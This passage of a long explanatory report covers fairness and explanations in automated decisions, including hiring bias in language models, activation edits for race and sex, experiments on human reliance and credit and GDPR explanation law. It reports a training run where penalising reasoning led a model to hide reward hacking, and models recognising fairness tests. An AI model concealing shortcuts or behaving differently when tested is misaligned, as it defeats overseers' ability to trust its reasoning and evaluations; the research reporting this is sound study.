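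Sometimes a model's written reasoning does reveal bias. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (September 2026) tested three models with public weights on decisions about people, using tables of personal data. It compared pairs of people who differed only in a protected attribute, with the written reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning removed the difference in treatment for some pairs but created one for about five times as many others. In one example, the written reasoning was openly gender-biased, and a reader could have caught it.

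Other research also finds that asking for reasoning is an unreliable way to reduce bias. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to questions about gender stereotypes where the correct answer was always that nobody could tell. Llama 8B's share of correct answers on BBQ rose from 43% to 76%, but on a set of questions about social and economic status, the share fell from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained specially for reasoning.

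Pearman and colleagues classified more than 27,000 pieces of reasoning. Logically sound reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before correct ones, and some biased answers contradicted the reasoning before them. The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be stereotyped. Most probes succeeded with or without written reasoning, and the researchers conclude that the bias remains inside the models. The probe results are weaker evidence than the answers themselves, because a model's internal state probably contains information about its coming answer whether or not that answer is biased.

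Asking for reasons can have side effects too. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 120 résumés. Asking for a reason did not consistently reduce gender bias, but it made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Most of the models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. An audit of the hiring decisions alone would have missed the pay gap.

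### Penalising what a model writes

A result from Google suggests that trying to fix biased reasoning by penalising it in training could make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the scoring also took the model's written reasoning into account. Google looked for reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

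Over the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

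A bank that penalised its model for mentioning an applicant's race would risk the same outcome, although the run was not part of any product and did not concern race or sex. The model could stop mentioning race while race still affected its decisions, and the bank would lose one way of noticing this.

### Tests of newer models

The large gaps in hiring come mainly from models released in 2025 or earlier, and more recent models do better in the available tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026) found no significant difference between Black and white candidates after correcting for multiple tests. It covered several recent models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026) changed demographic signals in CVs and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol rescore them. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly.

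One reason for caution is that models can often identify a fairness test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* describes a check in which Sonnet 5 had to choose what kind of task it had been given. It classified an undisguised test as a fairness test every time, a disguised one 48% of the time, and a single application 10% of the time. For another model, Terra, the figures were 100%, 71% and 44%. If models behave differently in tests they can identify, the results may not carry over to real applicants.

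A model's outputs also vary at random. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* found that changing the demographic signals altered the shortlists no more than running the model again did, and warns that this instability can hide a bias. Even if the instability affects every group equally, it is a problem for a candidate who misses an interview because of it.

Employers also cannot assume that any remaining bias will favour women and minorities. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. When the advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women got lower ratings than men. Advertisements that stressed "cultural fit" lowered the ratings of non-white candidates. These models have 3 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems,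 but a small recruitment firm could afford to run them on its own computers.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) traces much of the effect of candidates' demographics on models' hiring decisions to a late stage of training. Models trained only to predict ordinary text showed small demographic effects. Further training to follow instructions and match human preferences made these effects much larger, favoring women and Black candidates and disadvantaging disabled candidates. A description of that training stage would give an auditor a reason to test for disability as well as race and sex, which the reasoning in any one decision would not.

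### Finding and neutralising a direction inside a model

People with access to a language model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it calculates while predicting the next word, instead of relying on what it writes. Each layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers for every piece of text. A concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of changes across the whole list, while a single number usually means little.

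Karvonen and Marks looked for directions that correspond to race and sex. For race, they ran two sets of texts through the model, one with signals that a person was white and the other with signals that a person was Black. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. In symbols, with r₁ and r₂ for the two averages,

d = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ σ  and  u = d ÷ |d|

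Here σ is the normal spread of each number in the list. Dividing by it keeps the most variable numbers from dominating. Dividing by |d|, the length of d, gives a direction u of length 1. The position of any activation v along this direction is v·u, which means multiplying the matching numbers in v and u and adding up the results. The neutral point b is halfway between the positions of the two averages:

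b = ½ × (r₁·u + r₂·u)

While the model is working, the edit moves every activation to that neutral point along the direction, and leaves everything else about it alone:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Suppose a model has only two numbers in each list, both with a spread of 1. The average is (9, 8) for texts about Black candidates and (1, 2) for texts about white ones. The difference is (8, 6), which has a length of 10, so u is (0.8, 0.6). Along u, the averages are at 0.8 × 9 + 0.6 × 8 = 12 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, so the neutral point, halfway between them, is 7.

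Now take two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name:

| | Black candidate's copy | White candidate's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the edit | (8, 11) | (0, 5) |
| Position along u | 13 | 3 |
| Distance from the neutral point | +6 | −4 |
| Activation after the edit | (8, 11) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 7.4) | (0, 5) + 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 7.4) |

If the next layer scored candidates by adding the two numbers, the two candidates would have scored 19 and 5 before the edit and 10.6 each after it. A candidate with better qualifications could still score higher, as long as the qualifications affect the activations in some other direction.

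In a real model, a name does not shift activations so neatly along one line, so the edit leaves part of the gap. Karvonen and Marks applied it for race and sex at every layer in four models with public weights, and the remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. Although they had found the directions using short invented scenarios, the edit also worked on real résumés. Deleting names from résumés would not hide a candidate's link to a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are Black, but the edit reduced the bias even when such a link was the only clue to the candidate's race.

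The edit reduced some models' general ability more than others'. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, two models lost less than half a point, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 points, and the smaller Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. The edit also changed how many people got interviews. With realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%, while Mistral Small's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. An employer might then have to adjust its standard to fill the same number of places.

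This kind of disclosure is unusually practical because the developer who finds the direction can also edit the model, without explaining any single decision. But Dana could not use the direction even if she had it, and an employer that reaches a model only through a company's website cannot make the edit. A regulator can check the result by comparing interview rates before and after the edit, without accepting the developer's account of what the direction means.

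Edits need checking because they can leave traces of the information they were meant to remove. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports on a related method that shifts the average activation for one gender to match the other's. New probes trained on the edited activations identified the original gender 93.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. A stronger method brought this down to 63.3%, but it also removed some information about people's professions. Later layers of the model may also be able to use information that a probe can recover, though that information does not necessarily affect decisions.

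### Internal differences without unequal decisions

Inspecting a model's activations can also reveal differences between groups when its decisions show none. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to expertise. They compared activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with those for sentences by people who had studied it for years. The direction can affect decisions, since pushing one small model's activations towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%.

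The researchers then gave three models questions about professions, with a note describing the person asking. The position along the expertise direction changed with characteristics such as race and income, although these have no bearing on what a person knows about a job. In Gemma 2 9B, it was higher for people who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income. The complexity of the answers hardly varied with race or gender. In a hiring test with 111 résumés, signals that affect hiring also differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. A test of that size could easily miss a gap of a few percentage points.

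Fuentes and Mueller call a model biased if irrelevant attributes affect its internal representation of a person's capabilities. By that definition, these models are biased even when they treat everyone alike. If bias instead means unfair treatment, an internal difference is not bias until it changes a decision. Many people would still object to a loan officer who privately despised some applicants but treated them correctly, because contempt is itself disrespectful. It is much less clear that a pattern of numbers inside a model can be disrespectful.

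There is a better argument for treating internal differences as a warning. Fuentes and Mueller point out that unusual prompts or further training can bring out behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. Karvonen and Marks's models looked fair until the prompts included a company description, which shows how easily equal results can break down. But Karvonen and Marks also tried to use the race- and sex-related features inside the models to predict which ones would become biased. They found a suggestive pattern in a small number of models, but their results were inconsistent when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

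It can also be hard to tell whom an internal difference would harm. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a group with lower scores would not necessarily do worse. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) proposes a more direct test for credit decisions. The test adds the average internal difference between two groups to the activations for individual applicants, then counts how many decisions change in each direction. If shifting the activations towards one group produced many refusals and shifting them towards the other produced few approvals, the developer would know which group was at risk. However, the shift is artificial, so she would still need to test realistic applications to see whether the model ever refuses anyone because of this difference.

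## Whether people who see explanations decide more fairly

An accurate explanation can help Dana only if somebody acts on it. A loan officer who learns that Dana's postcode lowered her score by 70 points might approve the loan, assume that the bank has a good reason for using postcodes, or never connect the postcode with race. Researchers have studied such choices by giving people recommendations from a biased system, adding explanations for some of them, and comparing the decisions. Explanations have helped people notice that a system openly uses race or sex, but they have not reliably made decisions fairer. In two experiments, explanations made decisions less fair.

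### How fair a system seems

Many of the early experiments measured only perceptions. According to *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), Reuben Binns and colleagues showed people four styles of explanation for invented insurance cases in 2018 and found no clear favourite. Dodge and colleagues then tried the same four styles on predictions of reoffending from models they had trained on the Florida records. They asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of six predictions each, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half the workers rated predictions from a model trained on the original records, and half rated predictions from one trained on records the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias.

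The workers rated the adjusted model as fairer. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed if the defendant had been of the other race, especially when the explanation showed this directly, as a counterfactual explanation does. But these differences appeared only among workers who already thought it unfair to use race. A third of the workers considered its use fair or were neutral, and they rated the biased model no lower than the adjusted one.

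These ratings cannot show whether anyone would have decided differently, because the workers made their own predictions before they saw the software's. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) has the same limit. Its 267 participants judged descriptions of a fictional loan process. Explanations made them think that applicants received fairer information, and a right to contest decisions made the procedure seem fairer, but a bank could earn these higher ratings without approving any more loans. Having a person check the decisions had no detectable effect.

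### Bids for holiday flats

In an experiment from 2023, Wang, Liang and Yin, in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, measured decisions. They had online workers act as travel agents who bid for one-night stays in New York. Each client had a budget of $200 or $250, and each host had a secret lowest price, which the researchers took from real Airbnb listings. If the bid reached that price, the agent earned half of what was left of the budget. With a $200 budget and a host who wanted $120, a bid of $140 would earn $30 and a bid of $110 would earn nothing. (The researchers paid out a small fraction of these sums.)

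Agents therefore had to guess the host's price. Most had software that predicted it, and a control group had none. The researchers randomly gave the agents with software either a version whose predictions were strongly biased by the host's race or one with little bias. Half the agents with each version also saw SHAP explanations, which coloured each fact about the listing red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered that price. The analysis covers 459 of the 678 participants because the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or made implausibly low bids.

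The control group made fairly even bids to Black and white hosts. Agents with the more biased software offered Black hosts less, and explanations widened the difference. For two nearly identical listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host, the median gap was zero without explanations and 3.6% of the client's budget with them, or about $7 on a budget of $200. Across all ten listings, the gap was 1.1% without explanations and 2.3% with them. Both differences were statistically significant.

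Wang and colleagues also measured how far the software pulled each bid away from what people would otherwise have offered:

influence = (agent's bid − control group's average bid) ÷ (software's prediction − control group's average bid)

If the control group bid $150 on average, the software predicted $110 and the agent bid $130, the influence would be (130 − 150) ÷ (110 − 150) = 0.5. When the software predicted a price below the control group's average, the more biased version lowered bids more for Black hosts than for white ones. Explanations seemed to widen this gap, but that result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

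The incentives may explain why the explanations backfired. Black hosts in the data charged $135 on average, compared with $162 for white hosts with similar listings, so an agent who wanted to earn more could treat an explanation that race lowered the price as useful information. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations made the bias look like a hidden pattern in the market.

The effect did not last. When the agents made ten more bids without the software, the researchers found no significant difference between any of the groups. They caution that the agents had used the software only ten times and had not yet learned which of their bids had succeeded.

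### Loans, sex and women's colleges

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared a system that used sex openly with one that used a proxy for it. They took real records of small loans and gave each borrower an invented sex or an invented college, which was sometimes a women's college. In the first round, each of 350 participants judged whether ten borrowers, five men and five women, would repay on time. The software predicted that three of the men and two of the women would, a parity ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had moved the prediction.

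Between rounds, the researchers told all participants that the software's ratio was below four-fifths. Some of those who saw colleges also learned how strongly each college was associated with women, while the others got only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows changes in participants' ratings of the software's fairness, on a five-point scale, and in the parity ratio of their own decisions. For colleges, "disclosures" means disclosing both the software's bias and the link between colleges and sex. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

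| Comparison | Sex: perceived fairness | Sex: parity ratio | College: perceived fairness | College: parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with nothing | −0.89 | −0.13 | (+0.11) | −0.10 |
| Disclosures without explanations, compared with before | (−0.29) | (+0.09) | −0.42 | (+0.06) |
| Disclosures added to explanations, compared with before | (−0.01) | (+0.09) | −0.66 | +0.16 |
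| Explanations and disclosures, compared with neither | −1.01 | (+0.01) | −0.46 | (+0.03) |

Explanations made people much more likely to see that the software was unfair when it used a person's sex, but not when it used their college. People's decisions became less fair in both cases. When the software used sex, explanations lowered participants' approval rate for women by 13 percentage points, or about two fewer women approved for every three participants. The approval rate for men hardly changed.

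Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Those without explanations relied on their own ideas about colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon. Some who saw explanations accepted the software's assessment and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

Following the software's bias made people more accurate because the researchers had assigned the sexes so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, to imitate records from an unfair past. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 percentage points where the software used sex and by 2 where it used colleges. In both experiments, people still decided more fairly than the software, but they corrected less of its bias when they had explanations.

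Disclosures helped most when people also had explanations and college was the proxy for gender. In that case, they raised the parity ratio by 0.16, because the approval rate for women rose by 10 percentage points. Telling people about the bias but giving them only the general warning about proxies raised the ratio by 0.10. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from the fairness questions everyone answered between rounds. But people without explanations went through the same steps and did not improve significantly.

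The last row of the table, however, shows that people who had both explanations and disclosures decided no more fairly than people who had neither, so the disclosures only made up for the harm done by the explanations. Some participants were unmoved even after learning about the bias. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Goyal and colleagues mistakenly describe the bidding experiment as showing that explanations made people less fair even after they lost access to the software. Wang and colleagues found no lasting effect.

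### Choosing employees for training

*Reducing the incidence of biased algorithmic decisions through feature importance transparency* (Ebrahimi, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) also separated direct from indirect discrimination. In its online experiment, a fictitious tool recommended employees for a training programme linked to promotion, and explanations showed the weight of each input. The explanations were effective against direct discrimination, where the tool treated people worse because of a characteristic such as sex, but were of little help against indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion put one group at a disadvantage.

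This agrees with Goyal and colleagues' finding that people can recognise a protected attribute in an explanation more easily than a proxy for one. But the results of the two experiments differ when the system uses the attribute openly, since the loan decisions in Goyal and colleagues' experiment became less fair. This may be because the tasks were different. Goyal and colleagues asked people to predict who would repay, and someone may think it wrong to count sex against a borrower but still expect sex to predict repayment. Choosing whom to train for promotion is more obviously a decision about who deserves a chance.

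### Professors and teachers

An explanation can also make people overrule a system more often without helping them see when it is wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers, a task similar to the one recruiters face when they search the internet for candidates. Participants received a small payment for each correct answer.

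Each participant read 14 biographies with a recommendation for each. Eight recommendations were right, and the six wrong ones all followed a stereotype, presenting three women who were professors as teachers and three men who were teachers as professors. A third of the participants got no explanation. Another third saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research", and the rest saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two real models that gave the same recommendations for these 14 people.

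Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences were not significant. But people overruled the software 4.5 percentage points more often with gendered highlights than with job-related ones, according to Gallaga in *When Should Humans Override AI?*

Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations with gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, while those with job-related highlights widened it.

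A gap can shrink in this way even if nobody gets better at the task. Suppose a participant suspects the software of sexism and changes its label for two women from teacher to professor. If one really is a professor and the other a teacher, the participant has corrected one error and made another. Accuracy stays the same, but fewer women professors are mistaken for teachers, so the gap between women and men narrows.

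That is a gain for the women who are professors, but it depended on the software's errors all running in one direction, so that any suspicion of sexism moved people toward the right answer. Some systems use sex or race to narrow a gap, such as the one at the bank that set a lower cut-off for minority applicants. The same suspicion would lead a loan officer using such a system to undo the correction.

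The experiment also shows that explanations can change how fair a system seems without changing how fair it is. Participants rated the model with job-related highlights 3.5 out of 5 for fairness and the one with gendered highlights 2.5, although the two made identical recommendations. People intervened more when they rated the model as less fair. Those who gave the lowest rating overruled 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Both correct and incorrect interventions increased as ratings fell. A company that wanted its staff to accept a biased system could therefore choose an explanation that mentions only job-related words.

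### Why people follow explanations

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied it by asking 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and occupations with the help of software. Most participants had experience with machine learning. Explanations that gave the weight of each input did not improve their decisions, and made them more likely to accept the software's wrong predictions.

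Examples worked better. When participants saw two similar past cases, each with the software's prediction and the right answer, they accepted fewer wrong predictions, and they and the software together did better than either alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that people overrule a prediction when they have a strong view of the answer, when an explanation relies on something they know to be irrelevant, or when they have reason to think the software unreliable in that kind of case. Input weights help people only to spot irrelevant factors, while an example that the software got wrong is direct evidence that it is unreliable in similar cases.

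Some people also don't engage with explanations at all. Chen and colleagues cite research that found that interfaces designed to slow people down and make them think reduced over-reliance, though people liked these interfaces less.

These results concern accuracy, and it is uncertain how well they apply to fairness. A past case is a useful warning only if its recorded answer is right. Examples from a biased employer's records would make another unfair rejection look correct.

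### A parole experiment with unequal numbers of decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from explanations. The researchers asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole. They adapted the Florida records so that the same criminal histories appeared equally often for Black and white men and women. Each participant decided cases in three ways, in varying order: alone, with a recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the software was and against whom.

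The main results compare how accurately each participant judged Black and white candidates. The average difference was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts as well. The charts appear to have made people much fairer.

However, participants decided only eight cases alone, compared with 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and fewer decisions tend to produce larger gaps by chance. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap so that opposite biases would not cancel out, but this also keeps chance gaps from canceling out. A participant who happens to do better on Black candidates and one who happens to do better on white candidates both add to the average gap.

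To see how much this matters, imagine participants who treat both races exactly alike and get each decision right with a probability of 60%, which was about the accuracy in all three parts. With eight cases, each participant judges four Black and four white candidates. The chance of getting i of the four right is

P(i) = C(4, i) × 0.6ⁱ × 0.4⁴⁻ⁱ

where C(4, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of four. Multiplying the chances for the two races and adding up the combinations that give the same gap produces this table:

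| Gap in accuracy | How often it occurs by chance |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 28.0% |
| 25 points | 44.2% |
| 50 points | 21.3% |
| 75 points | 5.8% |
| 100 points | 0.7% |

The average of these gaps, weighted by how often they occur, is 26.7 points. The average is smaller with eight or 16 candidates of each race, because doubling the number of decisions divides the chance gap by about 1.4.

| | Decisions | Expected by chance | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex |
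|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

People with no bias would have produced nearly the same pattern. For the eight decisions participants made alone, the reported standard deviation between participants for race is 22.1 points, the same as expected by chance.

The last two gaps by race are a little smaller than expected by chance, but participants could have narrowed them by following the recommendations, whatever they made of the charts. The recommendations were right exactly half the time for each race, so anyone who always followed them would have had a gap of zero. The more participants relied on them, the smaller their gaps would be.

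Daish and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran a simulation before the experiment. They report that the different numbers of decisions made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. With 48 unbiased participants, the difference of 13 points between the first and last conditions would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone would usually produce a statistically significant "improvement". Giving everyone the same number of decisions in every condition would have avoided this.

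The charts also contained no real information about the recommendations. The researchers had no access to COMPAS, so they generated the charts with random numbers and paired them evenly with the recommendations. If the charts did make anyone fairer, they did so as a reminder that software can be biased. That result would not show that people can use an accurate explanation to correct an unfair system.

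### Which information helped

The clearest improvement in these experiments came from telling people how the system's decisions differed between groups and which input was linked to group membership, neither of which an explanation of the inputs includes. With this information, Dana's loan officer would know that the bank approves 60% of majority applicants and 42% of minority applicants, and that 70% of the applicants from Dana's postcode belong to a minority. The approval rates are an outcome disclosure. For indirect discrimination, Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly propose showing aggregated demographic information alongside the weights.

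A bank that already gives its staff explanations has good reason to add these facts. The evidence for introducing both together is much weaker, since Goyal and colleagues found no gain in fairness over giving people neither. The facts are also hard for a loan officer to act on. She can infer from an approval ratio of 0.7 that the bank probably refuses too many minority applicants, but she sees them one at a time and cannot tell which refusals to reverse. Goyal and colleagues noticed this difficulty in their own design. The developers could use the same facts to change the formula, which would treat every applicant from the postcode alike.

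### Professional decision-makers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with no training in lending or parole. Professionals know more about the task, but they are not always harder to mislead. Chen and colleagues cite research in which less experienced child welfare workers followed risk scores more closely than experienced ones. But in an experiment by Dell'Acqua, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality software, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

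*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which describes that experiment, is a study of professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs, and the recruiter could look through the suggestions or go straight to a manual search. The screens hid names, photographs and gender.

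Lists that recruiters made by hand were fairer to women and men than the software's suggestions, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the suggestions first and then searched for more candidates. The software gave no explanations, so professionals and software can do better together even without them. But the recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often based on how difficult the vacancy looked, so the fairer lists may partly reflect the kinds of jobs involved.

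A bank could test the effect of explanations by showing them to its loan officers for a random half of applications. If it approved 60% of applications from one group and 42% from another, it would need about 12,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in that gap. With n applications from each group in each half, the standard error of the change is √(0.97 ÷ n). The change must be 2.8 times its standard error, so the standard error has to be about 1.8 points, which requires n to be about 3,000.

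## Whether giving reasons to the person affected has reduced unfair decisions

Giving reasons to a rejected loan applicant makes lending fairer only when the applicant persuades the bank, a regulator or a court to act on them, because the applicant, unlike a loan officer who sees an explanation, can't approve the loan. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons to the people they refuse, which makes credit the longest trial of this kind of disclosure.

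### Reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate. In 1976 Congress extended it to cover race and required lenders to explain refusals. A Senate committee expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less inclined to discriminate. It also hoped the explanations would show applicants how to improve their credit and let them correct false information.

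A lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them (Federal Register, 2011). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, explains in its official commentary that the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and that these must be factors it actually scored (*Comment for 1002.9*). The CFPB requires no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

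Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons in several ways. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose the applicants who only just pass at Dana's bank earn £43,000 on average, have missed one payment and live in postcodes with an 8% default rate, which gives them an average score of 362.

| Factor | Dana's points | Average for all applicants | Dana's shortfall | Average for those who just passed | Dana's shortfall |
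|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 160 | 40 | 172 | 52 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −30 | None | −30 | None |
| Postcode default rate | −120 | −50 | 70 | −80 | 40 |

Comparison with all applicants ranks the postcode first, while comparison with those who narrowly passed ranks income first. For a linear formula, the first method is the same calculation as feature attribution. Dana's letter would probably list both factors either way, but a lender that scores 30 factors and lists four might include the postcode under one method and leave it out under the other.

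The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so Dana's letter might say only "income" and "area of residence". She could check that the bank had her income and address right, but not work out how many points she lost for her address or what would have been enough for approval. The lender must also name a factor even if its connection with repayment is obscure, such as the age of the applicant's car. That applicant has the problem Selbst and Barocas described, because she knows the rule but cannot judge it.

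Racial gaps in lending persisted after lenders began giving rejected applicants reasons. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied mortgage applications from 1990, when lenders had been giving reasons for 13 years. Lenders refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants, and part of the gap remained after the researchers accounted for differences in finances and other characteristics.

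The gap might have been even larger without the notices, but this is unproven. The duty to give reasons took effect in 1977, together with the ban on racial discrimination, and it applied across the whole country. Researchers therefore have no obvious comparison group of lenders that faced the ban but did not have to explain refusals.

### The American rules in 2026

American lenders still have to give reasons, but applicants can now do less with them.

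The CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they could not use a model too complex for them to give specific, accurate reasons. It withdrew this circular, and a later one on the notices that give these reasons, on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not dispute what the circulars had said about the law, according to *Federal Agency Interpretation* from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The regulation still requires accurate reasons, and a lender cannot simply tell an applicant that her score was too low.

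A change to the discrimination rules matters more. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

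Suppose an American lender used Dana's formula and told her by letter that her postcode had counted against her. Before the change, she could have argued under the regulation that the penalty fell mostly on one minority and that the lender had no adequate business reason for it. Under the new rule, she would need evidence that the lender had treated her differently because of race, for instance by deliberately using postcodes as a substitute for it, and the letter would not contain that evidence.

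Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still prohibit it. The Fair Housing Act covers lending related to housing, so it would not help with an ordinary personal loan. Courts may also overturn the change. Two organisations sued over it in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. A separate suit in the District of Columbia seeks to strike the rule down.

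### Whether European law contains a right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions include cases where the person consents or a contract makes such a decision necessary. In those two cases, the company must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

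Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about such decisions when collecting or obtaining their data, and to include "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the law's non-binding preamble.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. Legislators had considered putting one in the binding text but left it out. Under Articles 13 and 14, a company must provide information before it makes a decision, so the information can describe only how the system works in general. They thought the same words in Article 15 should have the same meaning. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other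 rights. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know the reasons for it, whether or not the law calls this an explanation.

Eight years later, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, sided with Selbst and Powles in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but more than five years later the parties were still in court over what the firm had to tell her.

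The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, because without one they could not effectively contest the decision. The firm must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not follow it.

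The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell, so the Court may have endorsed their method even though it rejected their reading of the law. A letter that told Dana only about her income would probably still not be enough, since the bank also used her address.

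A company could also send a false explanation. The Austrian court worried about this because Dun & Bradstreet's account did not fit the refusal. Its expert wanted CK to have the formula, the value the firm had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the firm had treated her like everybody else. The Court of Justice did not require all this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

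A regulator can check an explanation better than Dana can, because it can compare the company's account with the system itself. But this check settles only what the company must explain. If the expert's examples of relevant data, which included sex and address, were all inputs to the score, an honest explanation would reveal that sex had counted, but not that a penalty for certain addresses fell mostly on one group. CK's right to contest the result concerns her own contract.

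### Decisions in which a person has the last word

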